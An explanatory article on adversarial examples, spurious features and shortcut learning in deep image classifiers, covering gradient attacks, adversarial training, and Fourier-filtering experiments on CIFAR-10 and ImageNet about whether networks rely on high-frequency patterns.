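# What adversarial examples and spurious features show about generalisation and understanding in deep learning

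## Test accuracy, robustness and the puzzle between them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model err, though people still see the original content. A spurious feature is something in the data that correlates with the right answer but isn't part of its meaning, such as the grass in most photographs of cows. Both cause failures in deep-learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, even when those models have excellent test scores. An image classifier can label 95 in 100 new photographs correctly and still mislabel one of them after a change too faint for people to notice, or miss a cow because it is standing on a beach. Researchers disagree about what such failures mean. The network may never have learned what a cow is, it may have learned something real about photographs of cows that people don't use,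 or it may have learned roughly the right thing but apply it unreliably.

### What a test score guarantees

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. To make an image classifier, engineers collect images, label each one, and run an optimisation procedure that gradually changes the parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ over the training images $x$ and their labels $y$. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Good results on the training images are weak evidence that the network will classify new images correctly, because a lookup table of the training images would do just as well on them. Engineers therefore split the collection at random before training, train on one part, and count correct answers on the other, the test set. In-distribution accuracy is the share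 of correct answers on test data from the same source as the training data.

Because the data were split at random, test accuracy estimates how often the network will be right on further data from the same source, provided nobody used the test images to train or choose the network. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a 95% score is about 0.2 percentage points, so a second test set of that size from the same source should almost always give a score within one point of the first. This estimate does not cover distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Test accuracy also doesn't show how the network reaches its answers, since every decision rule that gives the same answers on the source's data gets the same score.

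In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated this with a toy problem, training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the training data favours shape, the rule people expect.

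### The discovery of adversarial examples

The failure in the star-and-moon problem needed a visibly different test set. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found failures right next to ordinary images. Most people in the field had assumed that a network which classifies a photograph correctly will also classify correctly anything that looks the same. Szegedy and colleagues checked this by searching for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. For an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the change $r$ that solves

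$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m ,$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine to approximate it. It worked on every network and every image they tried. In one set of demonstrations AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though to a person they looked just like the originals.

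Small adversarial changes can do more damage than much stronger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. People could hardly read the digits, but a network still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random sampling around an image would almost never find such changes.

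The changes also carried over from one network to another. Between two small networks with different layer widths, examples made for one caused errors in the other 6.6% of the time in one direction and 20.3% in the other, while larger random noise caused none. Between simple linear classifiers, the rate reached 87%. Szegedy and colleagues also reported that examples caused errors across networks trained on separate halves of the data. The transfer is uneven, but it is hard to explain if each network's weaknesses are accidental and unique to it.

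Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, that is, the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss fastest, and moved every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

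Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on a photograph of a panda, which became the best-known picture in the field. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image file, was enough to change GoogLeNet's label for it. The method also worked on MNIST. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, which leaves the digits legible, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, because the classifiers perform well on natural data but fail on inputs that would rarely occur naturally.

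### Measuring and training for robustness

To compare models, researchers have to fix how much an attacker may change. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed under a stated measure of size. The usual measure for images is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a change $\delta$ is within budget when

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

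On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common perturbation budget is 8/255, meaning that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. The budget is meant to allow only changes that don't matter to people. It captures these only roughly, since a slight rotation doesn't matter to people either but changes many pixels a great deal.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change within the budget. For $n$ test images,

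$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because "no change" is always within budget, robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images. For large networks nobody can check every permitted change, so researchers run an attack and report how many images survive it. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the gradient step many times, each time pulling the result back inside the budget. A figure obtained this way is an upper bound. A stronger attack may lower it.

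Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step the procedure attacks the current network, then adjusts the parameters so as to lower the loss on the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

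The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. Recomputing the attack as the parameters change matters because a change to the input that raised the loss under earlier parameters may not raise it under the current ones.

In the 2017 CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training gave a network real resistance to attack, though the measured accuracy depended on the attack used. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network kept 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty, so it still misclassified more than half the images under the strongest of these attacks. PGD attacks are still used to measure robustness. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond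 Softmax Confidence?* (2026) includes them on fourteen CIFAR-10 models at budgets of 2, 4 and 8/255.

Adding random noise to the training images does not have this effect. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it as a control on MNIST, and the error rate under their one-step attack stayed between 86% and 91%. An early form of adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%, but the adversarially trained network still had an average confidence of 81.4% on the attacked images it misclassified.

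### Features, spurious features and shortcuts

Robustness concerns whether a network resists a change to an image. Researchers use the term "features" to describe what in the image the network responds to. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the pictured object is. A feature is useful when that number correlates with the label. People need not be able to see the feature or have a word for it. The definition also allows for features that predict the label well on ordinary data but that a small permitted change to the image can reverse. The paper calls these features non-robust.

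Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task as well as the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from a group based at TU Darmstadt, illustrates this with the widely used task of sorting photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds do, both in the photographs and in the world, but a duck in a meadow is still a waterbird, so the background is spurious for this task. If the task were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be spurious. Other spurious features come from how people gathered the data. If a photographer signed every picture of a waterbird and none of a landbird, the signature would be spurious even though it predicted the label perfectly.

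A spurious feature is a property of the data that a model may or may not use. If the model uses it, the result is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails where the intended rule would still work. As Geirhos and colleagues admit, which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging, and for complicated tasks nobody can write that rule down, which is why people use machine learning for them.

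The standard illustration is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic before audiences in Germany in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary movements that the questioner did not know he was making. According to The Hinternet's *Horse Sense*, an essay on the case, Pfungst varied whether the horse could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. In ordinary performances the questioner was always visible and always knew the answer, so the horse would have behaved the same way whether it was calculating or watching him. Pfungst distinguished the two explanations by separating the cue from the answer, which no number of ordinary performances would have done.

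In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other an older kind of model, and both had excellent test accuracy on horses. The older model relied heavily on a source tag in the lower left corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures and which the field had overlooked for years. When the researchers cut the tag out, the model's evidence for "horse" weakened sharply. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the label changed from car to horse. The deep network had the same tags in its data but responded mainly to horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to it. Finding a spurious feature in a dataset is therefore not enough to show that a given model depends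 on it.

### A worked example

A model can score highly on an ordinary test while relying entirely on a spurious feature. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of them. A model that answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water, and "landbird" otherwise, scores 95%. On a second set with the pairing reversed, so that only 5% of the backgrounds match, the same model scores 5%. On a set where each bird is equally likely to appear against water or land, it would score about 50%.

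A second model classifies birds by beak, feet and plumage, and is right 93% of the time whatever the background. The first model scores higher on the ordinary test, so anyone choosing by that test would pick it, even though it uses no features of the birds themselves.

The ordinary test set does contain the evidence, since the background model gets all 50 mismatched photographs wrong and no others. But the average accuracy doesn't show this pattern, and someone can find it only by suspecting the background and labelling it in each photograph.

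Real networks seldom depend on one cue alone, which limits what a bad score on the reversed set can prove. Suppose a model relies on the background for a randomly chosen share $s$ of the photographs and identifies the bird perfectly in the rest. Its ordinary accuracy is $1-0.05s$ and its reversed accuracy is $1-0.95s$. With $s=0.2$ these are 99% and 81%. The 18-point drop is evidence that the model uses the background, but not that it cannot recognise birds, since by construction it does so in four photographs out of five.

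### Three failures that look alike

Discussions of brittle networks often run together three things that call for different tests. A model may overfit, which means that it has learned peculiarities of the individual training items. It may rely on a cue that training and test data share. Or it may do well under every natural variation that anyone has tried and err only under deliberate attack. Idealised cases of each would give these scores:

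| Failure | Training images | Ordinary test images | Images with the cue removed or reversed | Ordinary test images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to training items | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Reliance on a shared cue | High | High | Low | Depends on whether the attack can alter the cue |
| Error only under attack | High | High | High | Low |

Held-out testing catches overfitting, but it cannot detect a model's reliance on a cue that the training and test sets share. Some writers call this reliance "overfitting" too, which wrongly suggests that a test set would expose it.

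A model can make adversarial errors without overfitting to its training items. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of attacked ones. A model that simple can memorise very little, and its low error on ordinary digits also suggests it hadn't overfitted. Adversarial examples also transfer between networks trained on separate data, which is further evidence that they don't depend on overfitting to particular items.

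The distinction between a shared cue and an adversarial weakness is much less clear. Geirhos and colleagues treat an attack as a worst-case test under distribution shift, tailored to one model, and suggest that adversarial examples are at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning. The attack exploits a shared cue that people cannot see if the faint pattern it alters also predicts the label across the whole data source, but a fault in the model if the pattern predicts nothing. Robust accuracy does not distinguish these cases, because it is low in both.

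### The argument from brittleness to missing concepts

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked the question that these findings raise together. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the standard design for images at the time, which apply the same small filters all over the picture. If such a network is not learning high-level concepts, how does it manage to generalise so well? Their answer starts from the observation that there are two ways to do well on a test set. A model can capture what the images have in common at the level of objects, or it can fit superficial cues that happen to be present in training and test images alike. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

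1. Deep networks generalise very well to unseen test sets.
2. The same networks fail under changes, adversarial ones above all, that leave the object recognisable to people.
3. Training and test images from one source share surface statistics, and these statistics could be enough to predict the labels.
4. So the networks may have learned surface statistics and not the concepts.

Each step needs different evidence. For the first, dataset audits and newly collected test sets show whether the high scores hold outside the original collection. The second rests on experiments that filter images or set one cue against another, and on comparisons with people, who are needed to confirm that the object is still recognisable. For language models, altered benchmark questions serve a similar purpose. The most direct evidence for the third comes from training networks on data in which only the faint patterns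 predict the label, and mathematical models can show when such patterns suffice. The conclusion requires inspecting trained networks as well as comparing their performance with that of people.

The first three steps do not imply the fourth, which Jo and Bengio propose as a hypothesis about what networks tend to do. A network could use both surface statistics and something closer to the concept, like the model in the arithmetic above that recognised the bird four times in five. They also warn that it is unfair to compare a network's generalisation with a person's, since a person has seen objects under an enormous range of lighting, viewpoints and partial obstruction, while the network was trained on one dataset.

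Adversarial examples are also limited evidence for the hypothesis. An attacker builds them to break one particular network, so they show that some input fools the network but not what the network normally relies on. Jo and Bengio therefore removed some of the spatial frequencies from every image in a dataset. They could fix this change in advance, and it altered the image statistics while leaving the objects recognisable to people.

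## Image-filtering experiments and the high-frequency explanation

### Spatial frequency in a row of four pixels

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky gets gradually lighter towards the horizon, which is a low-frequency change. The hairs in a cow's coat alternate between light and dark every pixel or two, which is a high-frequency change.

A row of four pixels is enough to show what a filter does. A row with brightness values 11, 9, 11, 9 is the sum of a constant pattern and an alternating one:

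$$(11,\,9,\,11,\,9)=10\cdot(1,\,1,\,1,\,1)+1\cdot(1,\,-1,\,1,\,-1).$$

The row 9, 11, 9, 11 has the same constant part, but its alternating part has the opposite sign. The Fourier transform computes how much of each such pattern an image contains. A low-pass filter then sets the amounts of the fast patterns to zero and rebuilds the image, which turns both rows into 10, 10, 10, 10. A high-pass filter removes the constant part and keeps the alternation.

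Suppose that every photograph of a cow in a collection contains the first row in one corner, and every photograph of a horse contains the second. The fine pattern predicts the label perfectly in both the training and test images, but the differences are too small for anyone to notice on a scale from 0 to 255. A network that relied on this pattern would score 100% on an ordinary test. After low-pass filtering, the two rows would be identical and the network could only guess. An attacker could also reverse the network's answer by changing each of the four pixels by 2, while the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8.

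The high-frequency explanation of brittleness is that networks score well on real image collections partly by using faint patterns that vary over short distances and correlate with the labels, and that they fail when something disturbs those patterns.

### Jo and Bengio's filters

Photographs work the same way as the row of pixels, except that the waves run in two dimensions. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 frequencies in each colour channel. Researchers lay them out on a square grid with the slowest at the centre, and a filter is then a mask $M$ of ones and zeros over that grid:

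$$X'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(X)\circ M\big),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ reverses it, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry.

Jo and Bengio required that people recognise the objects almost as well after filtering as before, that the filtered images have clearly different surface statistics, and that a network trained on one version of the dataset do noticeably worse on another. Because the third condition requires a drop in performance, the gap they found does not estimate the effect of a typical harmless change. They reported no test with people for the first condition, relying instead on example images and on the fact that natural photographs have most of their energy in the low and middle frequencies.

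They used two masks. The radial mask is a low-pass filter that keeps everything within a fixed distance of the centre of the grid. On CIFAR-10 the radius was 11, which keeps 377 of the 1,024 frequencies. The random mask deletes each frequency with probability 0.1. Jo and Bengio drew it once and applied it to every image, so that it left the same mark on the whole dataset. They then trained networks of 92 and 200 layers on each version and tested every network on all versions. The 200-layer network made these errors on CIFAR-10:

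| Training images | Error on unfiltered images | Error on low-pass images | Error on random-mask images | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% | 18.15 points |
| Low-pass | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% | 10.74 points |
| Random mask | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% | 28.29 points |
| All three versions | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% | 1.88 points |

Most of the ordinary network's errors on low-pass images (first row) came from what it had learned to use, rather than from the information the filter removed. A network trained on low-pass images (second row) had an error rate of 7.07% on the same test images, compared with 23.37% for the ordinary network, so the images still contained enough information to classify most of them. The low-pass network's error rate was about one percentage point lower on unfiltered images than on filtered ones, even though it had not seen any unfiltered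 images in training.

Increasing the depth from 92 to 200 layers hardly helped. It reduced the gap for ordinary training from 20.21 to 18.15 points and left the gap for the random mask unchanged. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the pattern was similar but weaker. Errors rose from 1.88% to 8.31% under a much harsher low-pass filter, and training on the filtered images reduced them only to 4.90%, so the information removed by the filter accounts for a larger part of the increase on SVHN.

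The table does not show how the filter causes the extra errors. The filter may remove a cue that the network needs. It may also add something unfamiliar that the network handles badly, such as the faint ripples that a sharp frequency cut-off leaves around edges. The random mask deletes only a tenth of the frequencies but still doubles the error, which suggests that unfamiliarity is part of the cause.

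### Whether training on filtered images teaches concepts

When Jo and Bengio trained on all three versions together, the largest gap fell to 1.88 points. They thought it far more likely that the network had become superficially tolerant of the particular statistics in its training data than that it had learned concepts. They suggested that a different filter might produce a new gap, just as training against one set of attacks does not protect a network against attacks in general.

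If the tolerance is superficial, training on some kinds of damage should not help with kinds left out of training. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) published figures that bear on this prediction in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, although they collected them for a different purpose. They used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with fifteen kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. For each of thirteen kinds, they trained on the others and tested on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than after ordinary training in twelve of the thirteen cases, and fell by less than a point in the other, brightness changes. It rose from 54.3% to 90.2% under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and from 56.8% to 85.0% under glass blur.

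So the tolerance does extend beyond the training damage, though perhaps not far. Most of the large gains were on noises and blurs that closely resembled some of the other kinds. Fog gained only 0.6 points, though accuracy on it was already 90%. Yin and colleagues warn that training on a handful of corruptions often transfers poorly to new ones. These figures contradict the strong version of Jo and Bengio's reason, that a network learns to tolerate only what it has seen, but are consistent with a weaker version, that it learns to tolerate things with similar pixel statistics.

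If the original gap is evidence that the network lacks concepts, closing the gap must be at least some evidence that it has them. Jo and Bengio can discount that evidence because another filter might always produce a new gap, but that would be true of any system, however it recognised objects. They mention that people have trouble recognising objects in photographic negatives, and nobody concludes that people lack the concepts.

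There is a little evidence on this from inside a network. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, further trained a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and learns which to combine, on images with low- and high-frequency damage. The training shifted the network's attention but did not fundamentally change its sparse representations, the small sets of components that describe its internal activity on each image. This fits Jo and Bengio's suspicion that such training leaves the underlying concepts alone, but it would also fit a network whose concepts were adequate to begin with.

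### How much high frequencies can predict

Jo and Bengio's experiment shows that networks depend on something other than the low frequencies, but not that the high frequencies predict labels by themselves. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) looked for cases where they do. They split CIFAR-10 test images into a low-frequency part, which looks much like the original, and a high-frequency part, in which people can make out almost nothing. They printed eight images that an 18-layer network classified correctly from the original and from the high-frequency part, but wrongly from the low-frequency part. The eight images show that such cases exist, but not how common they are, because Wang and colleagues selected them.

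The same researchers then trained networks on one part only and tested them on ordinary images, with four different radii $r$ for the boundary between low and high:

| Boundary $r$ | Accuracy after training on frequencies below it | Accuracy after training on frequencies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10's ten classes gives 10% accuracy. All the networks classified at least 93.8% of their own training images correctly. Wang and colleagues concluded that the link between low frequencies and labels generalises much better than the link between high frequencies and labels. The absolute figures depend a good deal on how the networks are trained. For example, Jo and Bengio's low-pass network, with a similar frequency boundary, classified 93.65% of ordinary images correctly.

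A result from Yin and colleagues seems to contradict the right-hand column. They trained networks on severely high-pass-filtered images from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on images filtered in the same way. Accuracy was about 50%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The remaining patterns were so faint that the researchers had to rescale the images to make them visible in print.

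The two experiments used different datasets and filters, but the more important difference is in the test images. Wang and colleagues put the low frequencies back before testing, and Yin and colleagues did not. A linear classifier shows why this could matter so much. Split an image $x$ into its low part $x_l$ and its high part $x_h$, and split the weights $w$ in the same way, so that the classifier's score is

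$$w\cdot x = w_l\cdot x_l + w_h\cdot x_h .$$

If every training image has $x_l=0$, gradient descent never changes $w_l$, which keeps its random starting values. On ordinary images, the term $w_l\cdot x_l$ then adds a lot of noise to the score, because photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. A classifier trained only on low frequencies keeps random values in $w_h$ instead, but the term $w_h\cdot x_h$ is small. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only an analogy, but a similar effect would produce the lopsided results in the table above even if both parts predicted the label equally well. Wang and colleagues also rescaled the filtered images to the normal pixel range for training, which would have made the fine patterns stronger there than in the ordinary test images.

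There are thus three designs in use, and their scores measure different things.

| Training images | Test images | What the score measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Filtered | Whether the network depends on what the filter removed | Jo and Bengio: error up from 5.22% to 23.37% on low-pass CIFAR-10 |
| Filtered | Filtered in the same way | Whether the remaining frequencies are enough to predict the label | Yin and colleagues: about 50% accuracy on high-pass ImageNet |
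| Filtered | Ordinary | Whether a rule learned from some frequencies still works when the rest return | Wang and colleagues (2019): 62–77% from low frequencies, 9–20% from high ones |

High frequencies can be enough to predict many labels without being necessary. Yin and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network on low-pass filtered images, keeping only a block of 45 by 45 frequencies, about 4% of the total. It reached 70.8% accuracy, against 76.2% for a network that received all frequencies. Fine and coarse patterns in photographs are largely redundant with each other, and a good classifier can rely on either, but this result does not show which of them an ordinary network uses.

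Wang and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with its proper labels and another with the labels shuffled at random, so that it could only memorise. Throughout training, they tested both on low-pass versions of the training images. After a single pass through the data, the first network already classified about 40% of the images correctly from the lowest frequencies alone, while the second barely learned to use these frequencies. A network trained on real labels seems to learn the coarse patterns first and add the fine ones later, as these reduce the remaining errors. The eight selected images give the stronger impression that fine patterns decide everything.

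### Corruptions, and where the explanation stops predicting

If the high-frequency explanation is right, training a network to ignore fine patterns should help against damage that affects fine patterns and do little against other damage. Yin and colleagues confirmed the first prediction by showing that adversarial training and training with random noise added to the images both raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C under noise and most kinds of blur. On shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in poor light, adversarial training raised accuracy from 67.7% to 82.8%, and training with added noise raised it to 92.3%.

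But adversarial training and training with noise both made networks worse under fog and reduced contrast, which change an image mostly at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work by Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. In Yin and colleagues' own networks, averaged over all five severities, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 5 points on contrast and 17 on fog, while training with noise lowered it by 25 and 18. Adversarial training had apparently shifted the networks' reliance from high frequencies to low ones. To check this, the researchers added noise of one frequency at a time to test images. The ordinary network made many errors at every frequency except the very lowest. The networks trained adversarially or with noise did much better at high frequencies and slightly worse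 at the lowest.

That result supports the frequency account, but the next experiment counts against it. If fog harms networks because it is a low-frequency disturbance, then training on low-frequency noise should help. Yin and colleagues measured the average spectrum of the fog corruption and generated random noise that matched its strength at each frequency. Training on this noise made the network more resistant to low-frequency waves added to the image, but much worse at fog. Accuracy fell from 74.29% to 46.26% under the worst fog, and by 5 points even under the lightest.

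The spectrum records how much of each frequency is present but not how the waves line up with one another or with the picture, so noise with the same spectrum as fog looks nothing like fog. Yin and colleagues suggest a further reason: photographs consist mainly of low frequencies, so a network can ignore the high ones but not the low ones. However, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, got a network to resist low-frequency damage by training it on images with altered contrast, which is actual low-frequency damage rather than noise with a matching spectrum.

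Saikia and colleagues also tried suppressing fine patterns by adding a training penalty that smoothed the output of a network's first layer. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this cut the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9% but raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8%. To compensate, they averaged the predictions of two networks, one robust to high-frequency corruptions and the other to low-frequency ones. Yin and colleagues got better results with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of many image transformations. It gave an average accuracy of 86% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 77% for ordinary training, without reducing accuracy on clean images. It improved accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions as well as noise, so the trade-off between high- and low-frequency robustness depends on the training method and is not inevitable.

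### Whether adversarial changes are high-frequency

Several proposed defences were based on the assumption that changes too faint to see must be high-frequency. They compressed or blurred images before classification to try to remove the attack. Wang and colleagues formalised the idea in a 2019 paper. If people see only the low-frequency part $x_l$ of an image $x$, and a network classifies $x$ correctly but $x_l$ wrongly, then the network cannot be robust at $x$ for any budget large enough to turn $x$ into $x_l$. This is true, but it does not establish whether the usual budgets are that large.

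Their own defence based on this idea gave little protection. They smoothed the filters in the first layer of a trained network by mixing each weight with its neighbours, which makes the layer less sensitive to fine patterns. With strong smoothing, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to only 8.6%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. An adversarially trained network was 40.3% accurate under the same attack.

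Yin and colleagues explain why such defences fail. They found that attacks on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network contain more high-frequency energy than photographs do. But the network is also vulnerable at nearly every other frequency, so an attacker who cannot use high frequencies can use the others. Against an adversarially trained network, the attacks were already concentrated in the lower frequencies.

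Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argued that the high-frequency explanation came from testing on CIFAR-10. They used a close relative of the Fourier transform to compute which frequencies of an adversarial change most affected a network's output. On CIFAR-10 these were high frequencies, but they were lower after adversarial training. On ImageNet and its smaller version TinyImageNet, they were low to middle frequencies even before adversarial training. The difference between the datasets persisted with a second network design, smaller images and another measure of the perturbation budget.

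Ordinary accuracy showed the same split between datasets. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images after deleting a random 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. This lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest quarter made little or no difference outside CIFAR-10. Jo and Bengio's largest gaps and most of Wang and colleagues' 2019 results came from CIFAR-10, so the high-frequency explanation may be appealing partly because it was tested on a dataset that favours it.

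Maiya and colleagues also overstate their disagreement with Yin and colleagues. They found that training a network against low-frequency attacks makes it resist such attacks, and they present this as contradicting the fog-noise experiment. But the network in that experiment also became more resistant to low-frequency waves, even though it failed to perform well on foggy images.

Later work adds the network's design as a second factor. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the frequencies of adversarial changes depend on both the dataset and the network's own bias towards certain frequencies. Maiya and colleagues compared two convolutional networks, so their comparison was unlikely to reveal the effect of design. Vision transformers differ from convolutional networks even on CIFAR-10, where attacks on them work mainly through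 low and middle frequencies, according to *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025). One possible reason is that attention, the operation by which transformers combine patches, acts as a low-pass filter and weakens fine patterns layer by layer, an argument cited in *Beyond Compression* (2026). The dataset matters for transformers too. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), an ordinarily trained transformer relied less on high frequencies on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, though it still relied more on the middle range than an adversarially trained one.

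*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, against attacks confined to low frequencies, attacks confined to high frequencies and attacks with no frequency limit. With a budget of 8/255, all of them succeeded most of the time. Random noise in either band also disturbed the models to a similar degree. So although adversarial weaknesses do occur at high frequencies, prominently in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, there is little support left for the claim that they occur only there.

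### Frequency shortcuts

In the high-frequency explanation, the important distinction is between high and low frequencies. A group at the University of Twente has proposed a more flexible version, in which a network may use any small set of frequencies that happens to distinguish one class from the others. They call such a set a frequency shortcut.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, first tested the idea on artificial images. They divided the frequency spectrum into four bands and built four datasets. One class in each dataset contained frequencies from a single band, while the other classes contained frequencies from several. Networks learned the single-band class first in all four datasets, even when its band was the highest. In classification, at least, networks seem to start with whatever separates the classes most easily.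 Many people had inferred a general preference for low frequencies from earlier work, which found that networks fitting smooth curves learn those first.

For photographs, the Twente group used a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class, recorded how much the network's loss rose, and kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most. Then they filtered every test image down to those frequencies. With only the zebra frequencies left, an 18-layer network still recognised 80% of the zebras, compared with 96% before filtering. It also called 12% of the other images zebras, compared with 0.2% before. With the container-ship frequencies, it recognised 54% of the ships and called 19% of the other images ships. For most other classes, the network did poorly on the filtered images, recognising only 8% of airliners and no wagons.

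The false alarms make this look like a shortcut, because a handful of frequencies is enough to produce the answer "container ship" even when there is no ship. But a network has to give some answer to a badly degraded image, and "container ship" may be its default when nothing else fits. Testing random masks that keep equally few frequencies would help to distinguish these explanations.

Changing the network or its training mostly replaced old shortcuts with new ones. A 50-layer network depended less on the zebra frequencies but acquired a shortcut for airliners. Training on images with altered textures produced a shape-based shortcut for Siamese cats. When only the cat frequencies were left in the images, that network recognised 98% of the cats and classified 55% of everything else as cats. A vision transformer tested with masks computed for this network recognised 82% of the cats and 92%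 of the ships, so the patterns come at least partly from the data.

To see what shortcuts do under distribution shift, the same researchers collected drawings, paintings, toys and other renditions of ten related classes, with horses in place of zebras and fishing vessels in place of container ships. The 18-layer network assigned only 3% of the horses to the zebra class, but 43% of the fishing vessels to the ship class, somewhat above its average of 37%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the missing stripes exposed the zebra shortcut, while the ship shortcut still worked on the new images and made the network appear to generalise. Their point about ships is a good one, but the horse result is less convincing, because the researchers counted "zebra" as the right answer for a horse, and stripes are surely part of what "zebra" means.

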